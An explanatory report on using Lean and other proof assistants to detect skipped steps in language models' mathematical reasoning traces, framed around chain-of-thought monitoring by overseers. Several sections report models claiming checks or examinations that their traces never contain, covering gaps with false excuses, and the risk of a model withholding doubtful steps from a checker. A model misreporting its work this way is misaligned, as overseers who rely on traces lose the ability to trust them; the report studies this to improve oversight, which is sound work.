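# Using autoformalization to detect skipped steps in the mathematical reasoning of language models

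## What is a skipped step, and what would a proof assistant have to do to find one?

A large language model usually writes out its reasoning before or with its answer to a mathematics problem. This text is called the model's trace, or chain of thought. Sometimes the model writes that it has checked a case or derived a bound, but the trace doesn't contain the check or derivation. Translating the trace into a formal language, in which a program can test every inference, might expose these skipped steps.

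Reasoning traces matter even to people with no interest in mathematics. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), a paper by researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organizations, treats reasoning in human language as an opportunity for safety because overseers can read it for signs that a model intends to misbehave. The UK AI Security Institute lists reading traces among the oversight techniques developers use, along with monitoring a model's actions and probing its internal activations. An overseer who relies on a trace needs to know whether it contains the work it mentions. Mathematics is convenient for studying this because it has an independent standard for whether one line follows from another.

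### Lean, tactics and sorry

A proof assistant is software that accepts a proof only if every inference follows by fixed logical rules. The main one in this report is Lean, which Leonardo de Moura started at Microsoft Research in 2013, according to The Lean Language Reference's *Introduction*. Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are others. To prove a theorem in Lean, a user imports definitions and earlier results from a library, writes the statement in Lean's language, and then writes a proof, which Lean checks. The library is nearly always Mathlib, a shared collection in which Rothgang (2026), in *Introduction to Mathlib*, counted 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions. Lean is not an AI system, though people build AI systems on top of it.

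Lean users write most proofs with tactics, commands that each carry out part of a proof. During a proof, Lean displays one or more goals, each with some assumptions and a claim to prove from them. A tactic closes a goal, replaces it with new goals, or fails. *Tactic Proofs*, in The Lean Language Reference, explains that tactics assemble a complete formal proof, which a small program called the kernel then checks, so a bug in a tactic can cause a confusing error message but cannot make Lean accept a false theorem.

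Some tactics apply one named theorem, while others do much more by searching or calculating. The tactic `decide`, for instance, evaluates a claim using a mechanical procedure, where one exists. It proves that 2 + 2 ≠ 5 and reports that 1 ≠ 1 is false.

In Lean, `sorry` is a placeholder for a missing proof. The Mathlib Manual's *Control flow* describes it as a way to stub out unfinished parts while keeping a correct skeleton. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` but gives a warning. A user can also list the axioms behind a theorem and look for `sorryAx`, the axiom that `sorry` relies on. Since `sorryAx` can prove anything, a finished proof should not depend on it. But `sorry` is the natural way to record in Lean that someone asserted a claim without arguing for it.

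Lean can check whether a proof establishes a formal statement, but not whether that statement expresses what the author meant. *Validating a Lean Proof*, in The Lean Language Reference, tells users to treat these as separate questions.

### Translating a statement and translating a proof

Autoformalization is the automatic translation of ordinary mathematical text into a formal language. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) distinguish statement autoformalization, which translates only the theorem, from proof autoformalization, which also translates the argument. Proof autoformalization is considerably harder, and researchers have taken it up only recently. *LeanSide* (2026), which describes a system for helping students with proofs, similarly reports that the field has concentrated on translating statements and on proving statements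 that are already formal.

A formalizer translates text into formal statements or proofs, while a prover takes a formal statement and searches for any proof of it. *ProofFlow* (Cabral, Do et al., 2025) stresses this difference because a prover can prove the right theorem in a way that has little to do with the written argument. In one of the paper's examples, a single tactic, `linarith`, replaces three separate steps of the original proof. That is fine for checking whether the theorem is true, but it is a serious problem for finding skipped steps, because the formal proof no longer has a place that corresponds to each line of the trace.

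### One proof in three versions

Suppose a pupil in a first course on remainders asks a model why 30 divides n⁵ − n for every integer n. The trace begins by factoring:

n⁵ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1) · (n² + 1)

The first three factors are consecutive integers. At least one of them is even and exactly one is a multiple of 3, so 6 divides the product. The remaining step is to show that 5 also divides it, which is enough because 5 and 6 have no common factor and their product is 30.

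In Version A, the model writes "checking residues mod 5 shows 5 divides it too" and moves to the conclusion, but the trace doesn't contain that check. The residue of n mod 5 is the remainder after dividing n by 5.

In Version B the model writes "checking residues mod 4 shows 4 divides it too", again without showing the cases. This claim is false because for n = 2 the expression equals 32 − 2 = 30, which is not divisible by 4. The theorem at the end of the trace is still true, but the trace no longer proves it.

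In Version C the model writes out the work. Every integer leaves remainder 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 on division by 5, and the remainder of n determines the remainder of n⁵ − n, so it is enough to check five cases. For n = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 the expression equals 0, 0, 30, 240 and 1020, all multiples of 5.

### Four things that look alike on the page

None of the three versions multiplies the four factors back together to confirm that they give n⁵ − n. An omission is acceptable when the intended reader can routinely supply the missing work, and a pupil can do this multiplication in a minute.

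A skipped step is a step that the trace announces or relies on, but whose work is neither on the page nor routine for the intended reader. The missing check in Version A is a skipped step because the five cases are everything this pupil was meant to learn. If a number theorist had asked the question, the omission would be acceptable. Version B also skips a step, but the claim there is false, so no correct work could have supported it.

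A model can also do a step without writing it down. This case concerns the model's computation, so it can overlap with the others. A language model passes its input through many layers of calculation before it produces each word, and some reasoning can happen in those layers. *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* (2026) cites studies in which models planned internally before any written reasoning appeared. The model behind Version A may well have checked the five small residues this way.

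*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) contains an example of a written solution with visible signs of unwritten work. GPT-4o, solving a school problem about bananas, let y stand for the number left in a basket and wrote the equation y = 2 × y, which holds only if y is zero. Shortly afterwards, without mentioning a correction, it wrote y = 2 × 70 = 140, which is the correct value but does not follow from the earlier equation.

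The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-Deductive Methods in Mathematics* describes a related classification, by Don Fallis, of the gaps human mathematicians leave. A mathematician leaves an inferential gap when the argument they have in mind is not a proof, an enthymematic gap when they have a proof in mind but do not state all of it, and an untraversed gap when they never tried to verify directly that each proposition follows. Version B contains an inferential gap. Version A contains an enthymematic gap if the model worked through the residues and an untraversed gap if it did not, but the written sentence is the same in both cases. Fallis's definitions depend on what the author had in mind or tried to do. A referee can ask a human author about that and expect a usable answer, but a model's reply to an overseer is more text that is uncertain in the same way.

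Fallis does not think gaps are always a fault. Mathematicians sometimes accept proofs with gaps that nobody in the field has ever bridged.

### What the proof assistant tests

Checking a trace step by step means turning each step into a proof obligation, written Γ ⊢ P. This means that P, the step's claim, follows from Γ, the list of facts available before the step. In Version A, Γ includes the facts that n is an integer and that 6 divides n⁵ − n, and P is the claim that 5 divides n⁵ − n. *ProofGap* (2026) uses this form for its benchmark of 26,116 obligations taken from written solutions.

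Mathlib's name for the five remainders, with arithmetic that wraps around at 5, is `ZMod 5`. A close translation of the model's sentence is then:

```lean
theorem five_divides : ∀ n : ZMod 5, n ^ 5 - n = 0 := by
  sorry
```

Like the trace, the formal text states the claim without an argument, and Lean issues its warning. If a prover replaces `sorry` with `decide`, the tactic checks all five remainders, the warning disappears, and the step passes. The finished file doesn't show that the tactic supplied the cases and that the trace never contained them. Changing `ZMod 5` to `ZMod 4`, to match Version B, makes `decide` report that the claim is false. The cases in Version C pass, as they should.

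| Version | What the trace offers | Result once a prover has tried the claim | Should an overseer see a flag? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | An announced check of a true claim, no cases | Pass | Yes |
| B | An announced check of a false claim, no cases | Fail | Yes |
| C | All five cases | Pass | No |

The central difficulty is that a proof assistant tests whether a claim follows, and the claim that 5 divides n⁵ − n follows whether or not anybody wrote out the cases. Lean treats all proofs of a proposition as interchangeable, so its verdict doesn't depend on where a proof came from. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives an extreme example, "2 + 2 = 4, hence there are infinitely many primes", which is a valid argument with an enormous gap. Lean would accept the step on a single citation because Mathlib already contains the theorem about primes.

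Hamami ran into the same obstacle when trying to define a gap in *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*. On one definition, a proof has a gap wherever its author gives no formal derivation, which would make nearly every published proof full of gaps. On a second, a gap exists only where no formal derivation is possible. This definition catches too little. Researchers have proved the prime number theorem in Isabelle, so a "proof" that goes straight from the axioms to the theorem would count as complete. On a third, a gap is a place where nobody could routinely supply the derivation. This is closest to ordinary usage, but Hamami finds no precise meaning for "routinely". A pass or fail from Lean corresponds to the second definition, but finding the skipped step in Version A requires something like the third.

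Better provers do not help detect skipped steps, and they probably make it harder. Rothgang's list of notable AI formalization projects includes the odd order theorem and the Green–Tao theorem, both of which have very long proofs. A prover that can handle such proofs can also fill a very large gap in a trace without flagging it.

Informal checking has the same difficulty. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), language models acting as judges read worked solutions from which the experimenters had deleted a required computation. Asked whether the answer followed, the judges passed 78–99% of these solutions. Inattention alone doesn't explain this, because an answer can still follow when a step is missing from the written solution. A reader can often infer the deleted step from the rest, and the paper itself calls such a pass defensible.

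The Stanford Encyclopedia reports that the people who formalized proofs of the four colour theorem, the odd order theorem and the Jordan curve theorem found and filled several gaps in each. An automatic system would have to record such gaps, which a person does without trying. For Version A, that means translating the argument along with the theorem, writing `sorry` where the trace shows no work, and keeping the `sorry` even if a prover could prove the step. Gui and colleagues test for this by deleting a step's justification but keeping its claim. They count the translation as good only if it leaves the claim unproved or assumes it, so a translation that proves the claim fails, even if the proof is one short tactic.

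Marks alone would not be enough, however. A strict translation of Version C would also put a `sorry` at the factorization, since the trace never multiplies it out. Flagging that step would be a false alarm, meaning a flag on a step that is sound and acceptably written. The checker also needs a standard for what this pupil can fill in, and Lean's rules don't include one.

### Two meanings of "faithful"

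Researchers use the word "faithful" for two different relations. Gui and colleagues, and Cabral and colleagues, call a formalization faithful if it matches the text it translates, which here is a model's trace. Translation fidelity is a clearer name for this. Arcuschin and colleagues use "faithfulness" to mean the extent to which the steps in a trace correspond to the reasoning the model actually used.

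Either can be present without the other. The Lean theorem with `sorry` above has high translation fidelity to Version A, and its fidelity would be the same if the model had never considered any residues. Version C could be unfaithful even though every line in it is correct. Fermat's little theorem, which a model has probably seen many times in training, immediately implies that 5 divides n⁵ − n. A model might reach its answer by recalling that theorem and then write out five cases because a pupil would expect to see them.

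## Do models announce steps they do not carry out?

Version A was an invented example, but real models write the same kind of sentence. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, a problem from the 2024 Putnam, a very hard mathematics competition for undergraduates. The task was to find every positive integer n for which some positive integers a, b and c satisfy

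2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ

The correct answer is n = 1 alone. Claude gave an example for n = 1, though it wrote c = 2 where the sum needs c = 3. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2, c = 2, which fails. It then wrote that "after careful examination of the constraints" it had found no solutions for any n ≥ 2, but the trace contains no such examination.

The missing argument is short, but few readers would call it routine, and finding one triple that fails does not suggest it. Suppose n is at least 3. Then 3bⁿ is a difference of two even numbers, so b is even. It follows that 4 divides 2aⁿ, so a is even, and then that 8 divides 4cⁿ, so c is even as well. Halving all three numbers gives a smaller solution, and positive integers cannot be halved forever, so there is no solution. For n = 2, the step showing that c is even fails, and the proof needs a similar argument with 3 in place of 2.

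An older model, Alibaba's Qwen 72B, gave an even plainer example. A 1963 Putnam problem asks for which integer a the polynomial x² − x + a divides x¹³ + x + 90. Qwen proposed a = 2, which is correct, and wrote that the check would need complex numbers. It then made a false claim about the two roots and opened its next step with "After testing and verifying", although the trace contains no test.

### Shortcuts in Putnam solutions

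To measure how often this happens, Arcuschin and colleagues started with 326 problems from PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam competition problems. They used a language model to remove problems, such as yes-or-no questions, where a correct answer would be weak evidence of a real solution. They gave the remaining 215 to six models: an ordinary one and a "thinking" one from each of three developers. A thinking model is trained to write a long chain of reasoning before it responds.

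The researchers kept only solutions with the correct final answer, since a wrong answer may come from an ordinary mistake. Language models then split each solution into steps and marked the critical ones, those on the stated route to the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking switched on, judged the steps by answering eight yes-or-no questions about each.

A step counted as an "unfaithful illogical shortcut" only if the solution used it, never replaced or retracted it, and had no valid route to the answer without it. The step also had to be an obviously invalid deduction that made the answer easier to reach, with no acknowledgment of this anywhere in the trace. One example in the prompt is looking at a few cases and concluding that all cases are covered. One of the researchers then read every solution the judge had flagged.

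| Model | Correct answers (of 215) | Correct answers with a confirmed shortcut | Share flagged by a newer judge, without human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 | 13 (18.8%) | 34.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | 114 | 5 (4.4%) | 22.8% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 81 | 3 (3.7%) | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek R1, thinking | 172 | 2 (1.2%) | 9.9% |
| Qwen 72B | 41 | 10 (24.4%) | 43.1% |
| QwQ 32B Preview, thinking | 115 | 1 (0.9%) | 16.5% |

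The percentages for the last two models differ from the published ones, which are 8.7% and 2.4%. Those match 10 out of 115 and 1 out of 41, so the two denominators were probably swapped. (Two other tables in the paper give Qwen 72B 51 correct answers instead of 41, which would make its rate 19.6%.)

In all three pairs the thinking model took fewer shortcuts, but the counts are small, with 34 solutions across all six models. Arcuschin and colleagues call their rates a lower bound, and the last column of the table suggests they are right. When they used a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, on the same questions, it flagged 130 solutions. A human reviewer would presumably reject some of these flags. In a separate test on problems from the 2024 Putnam, which came out after the models' training data ended, the reviewer upheld 14 of 17 flags, but those came from a different judge.

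Counting only correct answers also misses many shortcuts. The researchers took the 13 problems on which ordinary Claude had a confirmed shortcut and had it try each one twice more. Of the 26 new attempts, 17 (65%) contained a shortcut. These were 5 of the 13 attempts that reached the right answer and 12 of the 13 that did not. Because Claude had already taken shortcuts on these problems, this rate can't be generalized to other problems, but it makes a random slip an unlikely explanation.

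When Claude later judged its own solutions in a fresh conversation, it called 17 of the 21 confirmed bad steps clearly illogical, along with 88 of the other 1,240 steps. These judgments don't show what it had worked out when it wrote the steps.

The table counts both illogical steps that are written out and announced work that never appears, so the rate for skipped steps alone must be lower than the rate for shortcuts by this definition. In a 2015 problem, for example, Claude got −2 as the sum of 2 + 4 + 8 + … by using a formula that holds only when the terms shrink. That step is illogical, but readers can see it and check it. The judge might also miss some skipped steps, because a model that skips the proof of a true and plausible claim might not make an "obviously invalid deduction".

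The same researchers found another mismatch outside mathematics. They asked 15 models pairs of reversed questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. By their test, GPT-4o-mini systematically contradicted itself on 13.5% of 4,834 pairs, often giving a plausible argument for each answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small thinking budget did so on 0.04%. Those arguments depend on facts about geography or release dates, so a proof assistant would be of little use in checking them.

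### What human graders found

*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) contains the largest set of human judgments. Its 13 graders had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) or reached the last stages of selection for it. They marked 5,062 proofs by six models: OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 3 Mini, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek R1. They accepted 43% of the proofs. About a tenth of the proofs each went to two graders, who agreed on 90.4% of them.

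Under their instructions, a proof passes if it would earn at least 5 points out of 7, and skipping "a step that follows without much reasoning or manual work" loses about one point. But a proof fails if it calls a step trivial when the reason isn't immediately obvious, or if it leaves out heavy algebra, even if it outlines the method. Describing a calculation therefore does not count as doing it. Version A would probably lose a point and pass, because working out five small residues takes a competition grader very little work.

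The prompt told the models not to skip computations and to say so if they couldn't prove something. The graders therefore treated an unjustified "trivial" as a sign that the model did not know how to derive the step. That is a sensible marking convention, but it rests on an assumption about the model that nobody tested.

The main results don't show how many proofs failed under this rule, because each proof received a single verdict. The 57% that failed include some with false claims or wrong answers, as well as those with missing work. The graders also saw o4-mini's lists of possible problems, which had separate categories for steps wrongly treated as obvious and for skipped computation. Counting those entries would only give the number of possible problems, because o4-mini was told to list anything doubtful and leave the verdict to the grader.

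In the corpus, models seldom flag gaps in their solutions. Dekoninck and colleagues looked at more than 1,700 incorrect solutions and found 114 containing a statement that the model could not solve the problem. All but five of those came from o3.

They also report that in more than 15 solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro instead cited problem G8 from the 2004 IMO shortlist, a geometry problem, often in work unrelated to geometry. The citations appeared where the model seemed to be stuck. Grok 3 Mini, asked to prove a fact about all acute triangles, appealed to coordinate calculations for particular triangles and attributed the numerical discrepancies to rounding.

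A correct final answer is poor evidence of a valid proof. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 had similar scores on a set of recent competition problems with definite answers when only the answers were graded. When graders also required a valid proof, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost 8% of its accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%.

Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Right Is Not Enough*, report a much bigger gap. They collected solutions by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B to 146 competition problems that ask for a final answer. Graduate students with competition experience checked the reasoning, and different people reviewed each annotation in three rounds. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the annotators found sound reasoning in only 58 solutions (39.7%), about half of the correct ones. The models gave 13 correct answers to IMO problems, and the annotators judged the reasoning unsound in all 13.

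One of the error types, "Solution by Guess", is close to the Putnam example above. It covers solutions in which the model spots a pattern or tests particular cases and then jumps to the conclusion. The others are circular reasoning, mishandled inequalities, calculation errors and logical fallacies. As with the Open Proof Corpus, the totals combine skipped work with work that is present but wrong. The paper is inconsistent about what one figure, 57.7%, measures. The text describes it as the share of flawed solutions in a sample of OpenMathReasoning, a public training dataset, but the table lists it as the share of correct answers to problems from that source whose reasoning was sound, which would leave 42.3% flawed.

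### Models from 2026

All the models discussed so far date from 2025 or earlier. *Not All Proofs Are Equal* (Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues, 2026) tests newer ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) and Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash (August 2026). Its benchmark has 382 competition problems with known answers. A solution passes if its answer is correct and a language model, GPT-OSS-120B, judges the justification complete, meaning that every step follows from the problem, an earlier step or a standard fact.

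GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93.4% of the problems. GPT-5.4, from March, passed 86.3%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 72.0%, Gemini 3.7 Flash 71.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro 60.7%. Qwen3.5-397B scored lowest of the 13 main models, at 29.3%. A failure can be a wrong answer or an incomplete argument, and the pass rates don't separate the two.

A check of the grading gives a rough idea of the split. The researchers drew 200 solutions at random and had GPT-5.4 judge each proof in full. Grading by final answer alone agreed with GPT-5.4 in 73% of cases. A solution with a wrong answer can hardly contain a correct proof, so most of the remaining 27% must be correct answers with inadequate proofs. That is a large share for models of this generation, though the sample includes both strong and weak ones. "Inadequate" again covers errors as well as omissions.

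In the same check, the researchers settled the disagreements by hand and found that the two-part test was wrong on 13 of the 200 solutions. In 10 of those 13, it had accepted a solution that left out an important step. Those 10 are 5% of the sample, not much less than the 6.6% total failure rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, the newest OpenAI model in the study. GPT-5.6 Sol clearly leaves fewer visible gaps than the other models, but the test isn't accurate enough to measure how few.

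Petrov and colleagues graded only the final response, not the reasoning that came before it, which developers of closed models don't release. The final response is written for a reader, so its gaps may not match those in the longer reasoning. An overseer inside one of these companies can read both, and might find more gaps in one than in the other.

### Brevity or skipping?

A competent mathematician omits some steps, and a strict grader could mistake a sensible omission for a failure to do the work. The grading standard matters. The Putnam study and *Right Is Not Enough* both evaluated DeepSeek R1 and a version of QwQ. In the Putnam study, a human reviewer confirmed shortcuts in 3 of their 287 correct solutions, or 1%. In *Right Is Not Enough*, annotators faulted about half. The problems were different, but the gap is so wide that the grading rules must explain much of it. The Putnam study's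 prompt told the judge not to penalize any step that an expert could follow, and the study looked only for obviously invalid deductions. *Right Is Not Enough* required every step to follow logically from the previous ones, without gaps, and describes no allowance for small omissions.

Even so, terseness probably doesn't explain most of their result. Their error categories are all flaws in an argument, such as circularity or guessing, rather than a mere lack of detail. In the Open Proof Corpus, the grading rule allows minor omissions and the models had clear instructions to show their work, so a grader had less reason to mistake terseness for an error.

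The 2026 results are a more direct test of whether graders punish brevity itself. If they did, models that write concise proofs should do badly. Petrov and colleagues measured conciseness by having a model shorten each correct proof as much as possible without changing the argument, then comparing lengths. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the most concise proofs, and GPT-5.6 Sol also had the highest pass rate. Gemini 3.1 Pro's solutions were on average 3.5 times longer than they needed to be, and it still failed on nearly 40% of the problems.

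When Petrov and colleagues added a mild request for concision to the prompt, the median pass rate across 11 models fell by 5.5 percentage points. A stronger request lowered it by 10.9 points, and the worst-affected model lost 31.7. They attribute this to models skipping critical steps or asserting them without proof. Some of the drop could come from the grader rejecting proofs that were short but complete. In the sample of 200, however, the grader wrongly accepted 10 solutions and was too strict with only 2, which reused an earlier pattern of argument.

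The same models could write fuller proofs under the standard prompt, so they could probably have carried out some of the steps they skipped on request. Developers who ask a model for short answers can therefore expect more skipped steps, even on problems the model can solve properly.

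## How does a step-by-step formal checker work?

The figures in the last section came from people and language models reading solutions. A formal checker replaces part of that reading. A formalizer restates each step of the trace as a theorem, a prover looks for a proof, and a proof assistant checks the result. Existing systems differ in detail but go through much the same stages in the same order.

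### From whole solutions to single steps

*Don't Trust* (Zhou, Staats and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind, built in Isabelle to pick out correct answers. Minerva, a Google language model, wrote 64 solutions to each problem. For each solution, a model translated the problem and proposed answer into a formal statement, and the solution into a formal "sketch" that contained the main steps but not the small justifications between them. Isabelle's automatic tools then tried to fill in those justifications. The system chose the most common answer among the solutions that passed, or among all 64 if none did. On GSM8K, a set of school word problems, it solved 79.4% of the problems when GPT-3.5 translated the statements, compared with 67.2% for ordinary majority voting.

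Zhou and colleagues left the gaps in the sketch on purpose, because even correct solutions omit low-level steps that Isabelle needs. Most of the benefit came from checking the answer, and the written reasoning added little. When they dropped the sketch and had the tools try to prove the statement directly, the share of number theory problems solved fell only from 31.9% to 29.2%, and the algebra results fell by about one percentage point.

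One example suggested that the method could detect missing work. The problem gave two numbers' least common multiple (3720) and greatest common divisor (8), along with one of the numbers (120), and asked for the other. Solutions that stated the answer without justification failed, but only because Isabelle's tools were too weak to prove it unaided. The other number is 3720 × 8 / 120 = 248, and a current prover would hardly need a written solution to confirm that.

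*StepProof* (Hu, Grechuk and colleagues, 2025) checks a solution one sentence at a time instead of as a whole. The system translates a sentence, has Isabelle check it, and keeps the result as context for the next. Hu and colleagues tested it with a small model, Llama 3 8B, on the correct solutions that come with GSM8K. On the first attempt, 6.1% of the solutions passed in full, compared with 5.3% when the same model translated each solution in one go. With up to ten retries for each failed step, 27.9% passed, which is still low given that all the solutions are correct.

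Step-by-step checking helps find gaps because it links each failure to a particular sentence. Translating the whole proof at once gives less information. *Process-Driven Autoformalization in Lean 4* (Lu, Liu et al., 2024), for example, labels everything before the compiler's first error as correct and everything after it as incorrect, so any sound steps after the error are marked incorrect too. StepProof also lets a user put an unproved sentence on hold. The system then assumes the sentence, shows it in yellow instead of green, and continues. This is similar to leaving a `sorry` in the proof, except that here a person decides where to put it.

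Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Safe*, brought step-by-step checking of model-written solutions to Lean. Safe is the main example below.

### Splitting the trace and choosing what to check

Safe first asks a language model to divide the solution into logically independent steps without changing anything, even mistakes. If the model's output is unusable, the program cuts the text at full stops and line breaks instead, which can split a decimal number in two. A sensible division of Version A, the trace that announces a check of residues mod 5, would be:

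1. n⁵ − n = (n − 1) · n · (n + 1) · (n² + 1).
2. The first three factors are consecutive, so 6 divides the product.
3. Checking residues mod 5 shows 5 divides it too.
4. Since 5 and 6 have no common factor, 30 divides n⁵ − n.

The size of the pieces determines which claims the checker tests separately. If the splitter joined steps 3 and 4, the claim about 5 would not get its own theorem. If it treated the whole trace as one step, the checker would test only the original problem.

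Some sentences contain nothing to prove. In one solution that Hu and colleagues discuss, a sentence tells readers to make sure they see why the previous step holds. Other sentences just introduce notation, as in "Let x = 5". For *FaithformBench*, a test of how formalizers handle single steps, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.2 to sort 15,082 steps from error-free solutions. The model classified 2,298 of them, about 15%, as just introducing notation. The researchers kept those steps as context for later ones but did not check them.

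In Safe, the formalizer (GPT-4o) then decides which of the remaining steps need a check. It is prompted to skip steps that are simple and intuitive, to check every numerical operation however easy, and to write a theorem for any step with a leap that is not very intuitive. *HERMES* (Ospanov, Feng and colleagues, 2025), a later system, leaves the choice to the model that is solving the problem, which calls the checker for steps it considers critical. That is reasonable for a tool meant to help a model reach correct answers, but it would be a poor arrangement for an overseer, because the model could choose not to submit a doubtful step.

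Safe's instruction about leaps is the part of this pipeline that comes closest to looking for skipped steps. GPT-4o might well notice that the residues are missing in Version A. But Safe does not record the reason for writing a theorem, so an unexplained leap and a line of routine arithmetic look the same in the rest of the pipeline.

### Gathering premises and stating the theorem

Few steps can be formalized without context. Liu and colleagues give the example "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." To state this as a theorem, the formalizer needs two facts from the problem: the sale price is $14.40, and this is 40% of the original price. Safe gives the formalizer the problem and all the earlier steps, and the formalizer must pick out the relevant facts. HERMES stores the steps it has already proved and retrieves the three most similar to the current one. Cornish and colleagues use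 a model to identify which steps each step depends on.

For step 3 of Version A, a reasonable result is:

```lean
theorem step3_A (n : ℤ) (h6 : (6 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n) :
    (5 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n := by
  sorry
```

Here ℤ is the set of integers, the vertical bar means "divides", and `h6` is the premise from step 2. Everything before the last colon is Γ, the facts available to the step, and the claim after it is P. In Version B the trace claims divisibility by 4, so only the conclusion changes:

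```lean
theorem step3_B (n : ℤ) (h6 : (6 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n) :
    (4 : ℤ) ∣ n ^ 5 - n := by
  sorry
```

Neither theorem mentions residues, so replacing "checking residues mod 5 shows" with "obviously" in the trace would produce the same Lean statement. By the time a prover runs, the checker has already dropped the mention of a residue check.

The designer must also decide whether later steps may use a claim that failed. If step 4 of Version B can assume that 4 divides n⁵ − n, the checker checks step 4 separately from the earlier mistake, so one mistake causes one failure. But in Lean, anything can be proved from a false premise. If the problem had been about n = 2 alone, the premise would be that 4 divides 30, and every later step would pass. HERMES avoids this by storing only proved steps, but if the prover fails on a correct step, later steps may lack a fact they need.

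In Version B, step 4 could pass under either policy. Its conclusion, that 30 divides n⁵ − n, is true for every integer, so a capable prover can establish it without the premises.

A bad translation can also produce contradictory premises, for example by requiring x to be both positive and negative. To detect this, Zhou and colleagues replace the theorem's conclusion with `False` and run the automatic tools again. If the tools prove `False`, the premises contradict each other, and the system discards the translation.

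### Compiling, proving and recording a verdict

Lean now compiles the statement with `sorry` in place of a proof. This catches bad syntax, unknown names and expressions of the wrong type, but not a statement that means something different from the original sentence. Safe gives the formalizer up to three tries to produce a statement that compiles. HERMES also checks the meaning by having a model translate the Lean back into English and compare the result with the original step.

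A prover then looks for a proof. Safe uses DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, a 2024 model, and allows it 16 attempts per step. Once the prover has restated Version A's claim in terms of `ZMod 5`, `decide` finishes the proof as before, but every attempt at Version B must fail.

Safe records one of four verdicts for each step:

| Verdict | When Safe records it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No check needed | The formalizer considers the step too simple to need a theorem | A sentence repeating the problem |
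| Formalization failed | No usable statement results, or the step is beyond what Lean can easily express | Some steps in geometry or combinatorics |
| Proved | Lean accepts a proof | Step 3 of Version A |
| Proof failed | The statement compiles, but the prover finds no proof | Step 3 of Version B |

Version C would also count as proved, so the four verdicts do not distinguish it from Version A.

Liu and colleagues print a real example that resembles Version A on a smaller scale. A model is working out when the denominator of a fraction equals zero. By that point the denominator is

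|x + 4| · |x − 1| + |x + 4| · |x + 5|

The model writes that the denominator is zero exactly when x + 4 = 0, whatever the other two expressions equal. The claim is true, but the explanation doesn't rule out the case where x − 1 and x + 5 are both zero, which would also make the sum zero. That case is impossible because the two expressions differ by 6. The prover split the problem into eight cases, according to the signs of the three expressions, and Lean accepted the proof. The omission may be acceptable because many readers could supply the missing remark, but Safe's verdict doesn't depend on whether they can.

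### Combining the verdicts

Safe is designed to choose the best of several solutions, so it combines each solution's verdicts into one score. It does this with a small LSTM, a type of neural network that reads a sequence one item at a time, with two layers and a hidden size of 64. The LSTM's input is only the sequence of verdicts, such as "proved, proved, no check needed, proof failed", and its output is a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the solution is to be correct. Liu and colleagues found that about 2,000 solutions to 500 problems, labeled by whether the final answer was right, were generally enough to train it.

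The full system combines this score with one from a process reward model, which is trained to score each step of a trace. Unlike the LSTM, a process reward model takes the text as input. The one used here estimates how likely the steps so far are to lead to a correct answer. Safe multiplies the two scores, with a weighting, so a very low value for either lowers the result.

To test the system, Liu and colleagues had four models write five solutions to each problem. Each scoring method then picked one solution, and the researchers counted how often its answer was right. These are the percentages on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems at high-school level:

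| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-Math 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution, no selection | 49.1 | 26.1 | 76.9 | 40.8 |
| Majority vote | 50.5 | 24.8 | 78.9 | 39.3 |
| Formal verdicts alone (LSTM) | 55.1 | 33.0 | 78.9 | 48.2 |
| Best single reward model | 58.1 | 34.7 | 79.8 | 49.7 |
| Best pair of reward models | 59.6 | 35.6 | 79.8 | 50.1 |
| Safe: verdicts and a reward model | 60.0 | 36.3 | 80.4 | 52.4 |
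| At least one of the five is right | 70.8 | 48.9 | 87.8 | 62.6 |

The formal verdicts alone beat majority voting for three of the four models and tied with it for GPT-4o, which is impressive for a network whose input contains only four possible symbols. But they did worse than the best reward model in every comparison, and Safe did best overall only by combining the verdicts with a reward model.

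Much of the improvement from combining scores does not depend on Lean. For Llama 3.1, adding a second ordinary reward model raised the result from 58.1 to 59.6, and using the formal verdicts instead raised it to 60.0. The difference between those two results is about two problems in 500. The formal verdicts had a clearer advantage for DeepSeek-Math, at 2.3 points. They seem to contain some information that the reward models miss, but it improved results only slightly on this test.

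The test also measures only whether Safe selects a correct final answer, not whether the steps that fail its check are the ones with errors. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Safe gives no precise score for each step, because its translations and proof attempts are too noisy. The LSTM could improve selection by using patterns unrelated to errors, such as the number of steps.

### How informative is one verdict?

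Liu and colleagues also ran Llama 3.1's solutions to 500 training problems through the pipeline and published the resulting theorems as a dataset, FormalStep. Of the 43,652 steps, 30,809 became valid Lean statements, which is 70.6%, although the paper reports 72.2%. The rest include failed translations and steps that GPT-4o considered too simple to check. DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 proved 25,017 of the statements (81.2%) and failed on the other 5,792.

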